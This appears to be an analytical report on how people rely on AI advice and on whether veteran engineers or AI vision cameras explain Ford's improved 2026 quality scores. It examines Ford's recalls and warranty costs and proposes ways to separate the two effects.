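A general warning that AI can make mistakes is less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people judged whether pictures contained more dark or light cells. On pictures where the AI gave wrong advice, people using it made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people without AI. Warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced the error rate only to 32%. The warning had more effect in the experiment's second phase, when the rate was 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

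*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, so people can trust an AI too little and still rely on it to reduce their own effort.

Being watched can make people use an AI's help less well. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tested workers with an AI that was 85% accurate, better than any of them could do alone. With its help, all of them improved and some beat it. But when an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, about a quarter of those who would have beaten it no longer did. Operators at Ford might react similarly if they think accepting an alarm makes them look careless to the process coach.

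One possible remedy is for people to judge before seeing the AI's answer. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that this reduced misses without adding false alarms. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests having people answer smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. For example, an inspector might answer "Is the tab flush with the housing?" instead of reviewing a "pass". On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers helped when the AI was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. Having people answer the smaller parts on their own avoided this imbalance.

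### Noticing that a camera has got worse

Judging first did not help when the AI was malfunctioning. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

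The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, although the unaided judgements of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer stayed about as good as before. By the end, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, only 18 said they had noticed any. Many had started to doubt themselves instead, as their confidence dropped faster than their trust in the AI.

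An operator can check an alarm by pushing on the plug, which gives clearer evidence than a doctor gets from listening to a heart murmur. But this check helps only when the camera raises an alarm, and a camera that starts to miss defects raises fewer alarms. Suppose a dirty lens reduces the hypothetical camera's catch rate from 95% to 70%. True alarms fall from 19 to 14 in 10,000 parts, while the 100 false alarms continue. Nobody at the station is likely to notice the total drop from 119 to 114.

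Schlicker and colleagues suggest that organisations monitor AI systems with tools that track changes across many cases, instead of leaving this to the person using the AI. A plant could run 50 known defective parts past the camera every week. A camera that is working properly would catch 47 or 48 of them, and the one with the dirty lens would catch about 35. The plant could also count the faults that later checks find, as Van Dyke did with its oil pumps, but by then the bad parts have already left the station.

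## What Ford's quality results show about the veterans and the AI

Owners of new Fords reported far fewer problems than owners did a year earlier, according to a JD Power survey published on 25 June 2026. Yet Ford recalled more vehicles in the first nine months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. These results don't conflict, because the survey covers new vehicles and most of the recalled ones are older. Neither result shows how much the veteran engineers or the cameras helped, since Ford changed many other things in the same years.

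### From average to first

JD Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026) presents this year's Initial Quality Study. The firm surveyed 78,514 buyers and lessees of 2026 models after 90 days of ownership. It asked them 227 questions and added dealers' records of repair visits. The score is the number of problems per 100 vehicles (PP100), so lower is better.

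Ford scored 152, the best of any mass-market brand, ahead of Nissan on 156 and Buick on 162. Only two premium brands, Porsche and Genesis, did better. Ford says its score improved by 41 points, which would make last year's score 193.

| PP100 | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | 41 |
| Industry average | 192 | 175 | 17 |
| Ford compared with average | 1 worse | 23 better | 24 |

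Ford improved by 41 points and the industry by 17, the industry's best year-on-year improvement since 1997. The veterans and the cameras account for at most part of the 24-point difference, unless Ford also needed them to keep up with the industry.

With this many respondents, a 41-point change is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the four-point lead over Nissan might be. JD Power's announcement gives no margin of error.

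The timing doesn't quite fit either explanation. Ford recruited the veterans over three years and kept adding cameras throughout, but its quality was still only average in 2025. Design changes take years to reach customers, so the 2026 models may be the first with many parts that the veterans reviewed. A sudden jump could also come from one large improvement in software.

### Cupholders, screens and seats

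If an owner can't fit a water bottle into the cupholder, that counts as a problem in the score, just as an engine failure does. Cupholders contributed more than any other item to the industry's improvement this year. A brand can therefore improve its score by making its vehicles less annoying, without assembling them any better.

Ford improved most in infotainment, which covers the touchscreen, its software and its connection to the owner's phone. It was the only category in which the industry got worse. Ford's American press release puts its infotainment score 12.2 points ahead of the industry average, while the Canadian version puts it 11 points ahead. The American figure may compare Ford with mass-market brands, which average 44.4 points in this category, and the Canadian one may also include premium brands, which average 38.3.

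Infotainment accounts for about half of Ford's lead. It makes up 11 points of Ford's 23-point lead over the whole industry, and 12.2 points of its 25-point lead over the mass-market average of 177.

The veterans and the cameras are unlikely to explain much of that half. Poon's department is hardware engineering, and the cameras check how workers have fitted parts. When a phone keeps disconnecting, the cause is usually software, and the Canadian version credits Ford's infotainment gain to software. Still, a loose connector can blank a screen, and some of the veterans may be electronics specialists. The other 12 or 13 points of the lead come from everything else, including engines and transmissions, where Ford reports a significant improvement but gives no figure.

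A rare but dangerous fault hardly affects a JD Power score. In July, Ford recalled 79,579 Explorer and Lincoln Aviator SUVs because the driver's seat could recline by itself and trap a passenger behind it. Ford had received 133 reports by late June, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026). Even if JD Power had surveyed the owners of all the recalled vehicles and every one of those 133 had reported the fault, the score would have risen by less than 0.2 problems per 100 vehicles (PP100). The Explorer finished in the top three of its segment.

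JD Power also gives awards to plants, based only on defects and malfunctions. These exclude design-related problems, so they are closer to what a camera or an operator can influence. The top award went to a Toyota plant in Japan and the gold award for the Americas to a Hyundai plant in Mexico. Two Porsche plants shared the gold award for Europe and Africa. A Ford plant may have come a close second, so the awards are weak evidence against Ford's factories. However, Ford's first place is in the broader measure, which also counts improvements such as better software and more convenient cupholders.

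### What Ford credits for the improvement

Ford's press release credits several changes, which should affect different kinds of fault.

| Change | Where its effect should be clearest |
|---|---|
| Design reviews by veteran engineers | New and redesigned parts |
| Earlier work with suppliers | Bought-in parts, especially on new models |
| Support for operators' ideas | Assembly faults at particular stations |
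| More software testing | Infotainment and other software |
| Engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality in one organisation | Everywhere |
| Two-thirds of senior industrial leaders replaced | Everywhere |

This year Ford also merged its digital and design teams into that organisation. Ford says the extra software testing catches bugs far earlier in development, but gives no figure. It also says that working with suppliers earlier cut "launch issues" by 30% in a year, but doesn't define a launch issue. The veterans look for weak points at the same stage of development, so some of that reduction could be their work.

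Only the Canadian version of the announcement mentions AI. Currie's remark about investing in AI vision systems comes from that version, where Ford also lists those systems among the reasons for the result. The American release has the same quotation without the mention of AI. Ford has not explained the difference.

In a television interview that Rogelberg quotes, Farley mentioned Ford's AI vision tools and then said, "But most of all, it's just old-fashioned hard work". Executives have reasons to praise their workers after a success, so his remark isn't a measurement either, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI rescued Ford's quality.

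### Fewer recalls, more vehicles

Ford issued 153 recalls in the United States in 2025. The previous record for any carmaker was 77, according to *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year* (Fox Business, 2025). The latest figures below come from *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026), which uses the regulator's data.

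| Period | Ford recalls | Vehicles affected |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 153 | 12,958,128 |
| 2026, to 28 July | 61 | 13,518,991 |
| 2026, to 24 September | 75 | 14,037,387 |

At that rate Ford would finish 2026 with about 100 recalls, a third fewer than in 2025. The number of recalled vehicles has risen mainly because a few of the recalls are very large. One covers 4.4 million vehicles with a software fault that could disable a trailer's brakes and lights, which Ford is fixing with an over-the-air update. The totals also count a vehicle again each time Ford recalls it for a different fault.

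Some recalls repeat earlier ones. In June, Ford recalled more than 387,000 vehicles from 2012 to 2020 for a second time because the first repairs had failed (Hughes, 2026, *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles*). Such recalls show that Ford had trouble repairing old vehicles, but they don't measure how well it designs new ones.

Pressure from the regulator also raises the recall count. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) separates recalls the agency influenced from those it did not. Across all makers, influenced vehicle recalls rose from 40 in 2024 to 102 in 2025, while other vehicle recalls fell from 910 to 789. The report doesn't show how many of the 102 were Ford's, but the trend supports what Brooks told LaReau about the agency's pressure on the company. NHTSA fined Ford in late 2024 for breaking recall rules, and Ford agreed to three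 years of closer supervision.

In 2025 Ford also said the increase in recalls reflected a strategy of finding and fixing faults quickly, and that it had more than doubled its teams of safety and technical experts. This is plausible, since more people looking for faults will find more of them. But if Ford credits a rise in recalls to diligence and a later fall to better quality, it is interpreting either change in its own favor.

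### Do the recalls come from old designs?

Galhotra told reporters in June that recalls would "steadily come down with the newer vehicles", but could not say when. His reasoning is sound, because design changes can take years to reduce recalls. If a veteran who joined in late 2023 persuaded a team to change a bracket that would have cracked after six years, the new bracket might reach customers in 2026, after the team had tested it and a supplier had made it. The change would prevent a recall in about 2032, but the old brackets in earlier vehicles would keep cracking in the meantime.

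Some real delays are even longer. In April 2026, Ford recalled 1.4 million F-150 pickups from the 2015 to 2017 model years because they could downshift unexpectedly. Two of its big 2025 recalls, for faulty rear-view cameras on vehicles from 2015 to 2020, covered about 2.9 million vehicles in the United States, more than a fifth of the vehicles Ford recalled that year.

Motor1's *Ford Has Already Recalled 9.8 Million Cars This Year* (2026) lists the recalls up to 5 May with their model years, which allows a rough test of Galhotra's argument. Leaving out one recall of engine heaters sold separately, they fall into four groups:

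| Model years covered | Recalls | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None later than 2023 | 6 | 2.96 million |
| From before 2023 to 2024 or later | 7 | 6.38 million |
| Starting in 2023 or 2024 | 4 | 0.35 million |
| Only 2025 or later | 16 | 0.12 million |

About 95% of the vehicles are in recalls that include model years before 2023, so Galhotra is right that old designs account for most of the total. But about two-thirds are in recalls that also include model years 2024 or later. Ford kept building vehicles with those faults after it began recruiting veterans. The trailer fault, for instance, affects F-150s from 2021 to 2026. The veterans' reviews happen before production, so the veterans may never have re-examined parts and software already in use.

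Almost half of the recalls cover only 2025 or later models, which means Ford is still introducing new faults. These recalls are small, averaging fewer than 8,000 vehicles. That could be a good sign that Ford is finding faults early, when there are fewer vehicles to repair, but it is also expected for models that have not been on sale for long. Faults that take ten years to appear can't show up in this row yet, so its small total doesn't show that the new designs are more durable.

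One of the smallest recalls seems to be a success for Ford's inspections. It covers 278 Explorers and Mustangs with incorrectly installed piston circlips, apparently the fault that workers found by taking an engine apart. It adds one recall to the annual count, just as the trailer recall does.

Other recalls are less encouraging about the checks in the plants. Ford recalled 4,351 commercial and motorhome chassis from 2025 and 2026 because a nut was missing from the front axle hub, and nearly 180,000 newer Broncos and Rangers because of a loose bolt in a front seat frame. Cameras and people should catch a missing nut. Motor1 doesn't say whether either fault arose at Ford or at a supplier, or whether cameras were set up to check those vehicles for it.

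The reclining seat fault is harder for Ford to blame on the past, because Ford built the affected SUVs between November 2025 and June 2026, after the weekly reviews had begun. Ford traced the fault to a motor from a new supplier. Autoblog's *10 Car Brands With the Most Recalls in 2025* (2026) notes that many recalls begin with suppliers. But a design review is meant to check a new motor together with the software that controls it. Ford hasn't said whether the veterans reviewed this one. This fault alone doesn't show that the reviews fail in general, because nobody outside Ford knows how many faults they have stopped.

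A fairer test would compare model years at the same age. For each model year from 2020 to 2025, Ford could divide the number of vehicles recalled within 18 months of sale by the number sold. If the reviews work, the rate should fall for the later years, although more aggressive recalling would hide some of the improvement. Even Ford will have to wait longer to measure slow faults such as the cracking bracket.

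### Have warranty costs fallen?

Ford says its warranty costs fell in 2025, but its accounts show that the result depends heavily on what counts as a warranty cost. When Ford sells a vehicle, it sets aside money for expected repairs, then adjusts that amount as claims come in. edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies* reproduces the relevant note from Ford's annual report, which combines ordinary warranty repairs with recalls and similar campaigns.

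| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid out during the year | 5,831 | 5,733 |
| Set aside for new warranties | 6,294 | 6,707 |
| Added for existing warranties | 2,690 | 2,266 |
| Total set aside (the two rows above) | 8,984 | 8,973 |
| Expected future costs at year end | 14,032 | 17,190 |

Payments fell by less than 2%, and the total set aside hardly changed. Ford may have meant a narrower figure. In a July 2025 filing about a fuel-injector recall, Ford (2025) said it would treat the $570 million cost as a "special item", which excludes it from the adjusted profit that the company emphasises. Without that recall, the total set aside would have fallen by about $580 million, provided Ford had no similar items to remove in 2024. Ford also said that third-quarter warranty costs fell by $450 million, according to StatementDog's *福特汽車 (F) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese transcript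 of Ford's call with analysts.

Rogelberg's figure of $4.8 billion a year for recalls by mid-2024 is probably too high for recalls alone. It would leave only about $1 billion of Ford's 2024 payments for ordinary warranty repairs, which is implausibly little for a company of Ford's size. The figure is more likely the 2023 total for recalls and warranty repairs combined. OpenCapital, a financial data site, calculates that these combined payments grew by an average of 9.7% a year between 2021 and 2025. Steady growth at that rate would put the 2023 total at just under $4.8 billion.

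Ford's total charge for new and existing warranties fell by about 42% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. OpenCapital's *Product Warranty Accrual Warranties Issued* shows that Ford set aside $1.37 billion for new warranties, down from $1.69 billion. It also cut its estimate for existing warranties by $189 million, after raising it by $356 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to OpenCapital's *Product Warranty Accrual Preexisting Increase Decrease*. Warranty payments still rose by 2.1%, to $1.49 billion.

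One would expect to see this first if newer vehicles were better, because the forecast would improve while Ford was still paying to repair the old ones. But Ford also sets aside less when it sells fewer vehicles, and its estimate for existing warranties can fall because suppliers agree to pay a larger share. One quarter is also a short period. After Ford's third-quarter results, Whiston (2026) judged in *Ford Earnings* that the company was controlling its warranty costs well, but gave no figure.

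### How Ford could separate the two effects

The Ford Expedition finished in the top three of its segment after getting a new design, more inspectors and more cameras all at once, so the result doesn't show which of these changes helped.

Ford could learn more by following one kind of fault across several plants and designs. Suppose it has an old plug that workers can leave half inserted and a redesigned one that is harder to get wrong. Some plants have a camera at that station and others don't. These invented figures are warranty claims for loose plugs per 10,000 vehicles in the first year:

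| | No camera | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Old plug | 40 | 10 |
| Redesigned plug | 8 | 2 |

The camera prevents three-quarters of the claims with either plug, and the redesign prevents four-fifths with or without a camera. Together they prevent 38 claims, but there is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the more faults the veterans design out, the fewer are left for the cameras to catch. If the redesign comes first, it prevents 32 claims and the camera prevents another 6. If the camera comes first, it prevents 30 and the redesign prevents another 8.

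A simple comparison of plants could still mislead, because Ford probably puts cameras where it has the most trouble. A better comparison would be between the change in claims at a plant after it installs a camera and the change over the same months at a plant that builds the same vehicle without one. New executives and the merged organisation affect both plants, so their effects would largely cancel out.

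The veterans' effect is harder to test because their reviews are mandatory, so there may be few new designs that they haven't reviewed. But they joined over three years and specialise in different technologies. If the brake specialists arrived in 2023 and the seat specialists in 2025, faults in newly designed brakes should have started to fall about two years earlier than faults in newly designed seats. Ford would have to leave out faults that its cameras check for, to avoid mixing the veterans' effect with the AI's.

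Ford should already have most of the records for this. It can use the VIN to match a MAIVS camera's result for a particular plug with any later warranty claim on the same vehicle. To assess the veterans' work, it would also need the date of each design review and a list of the parts that changed because of it.
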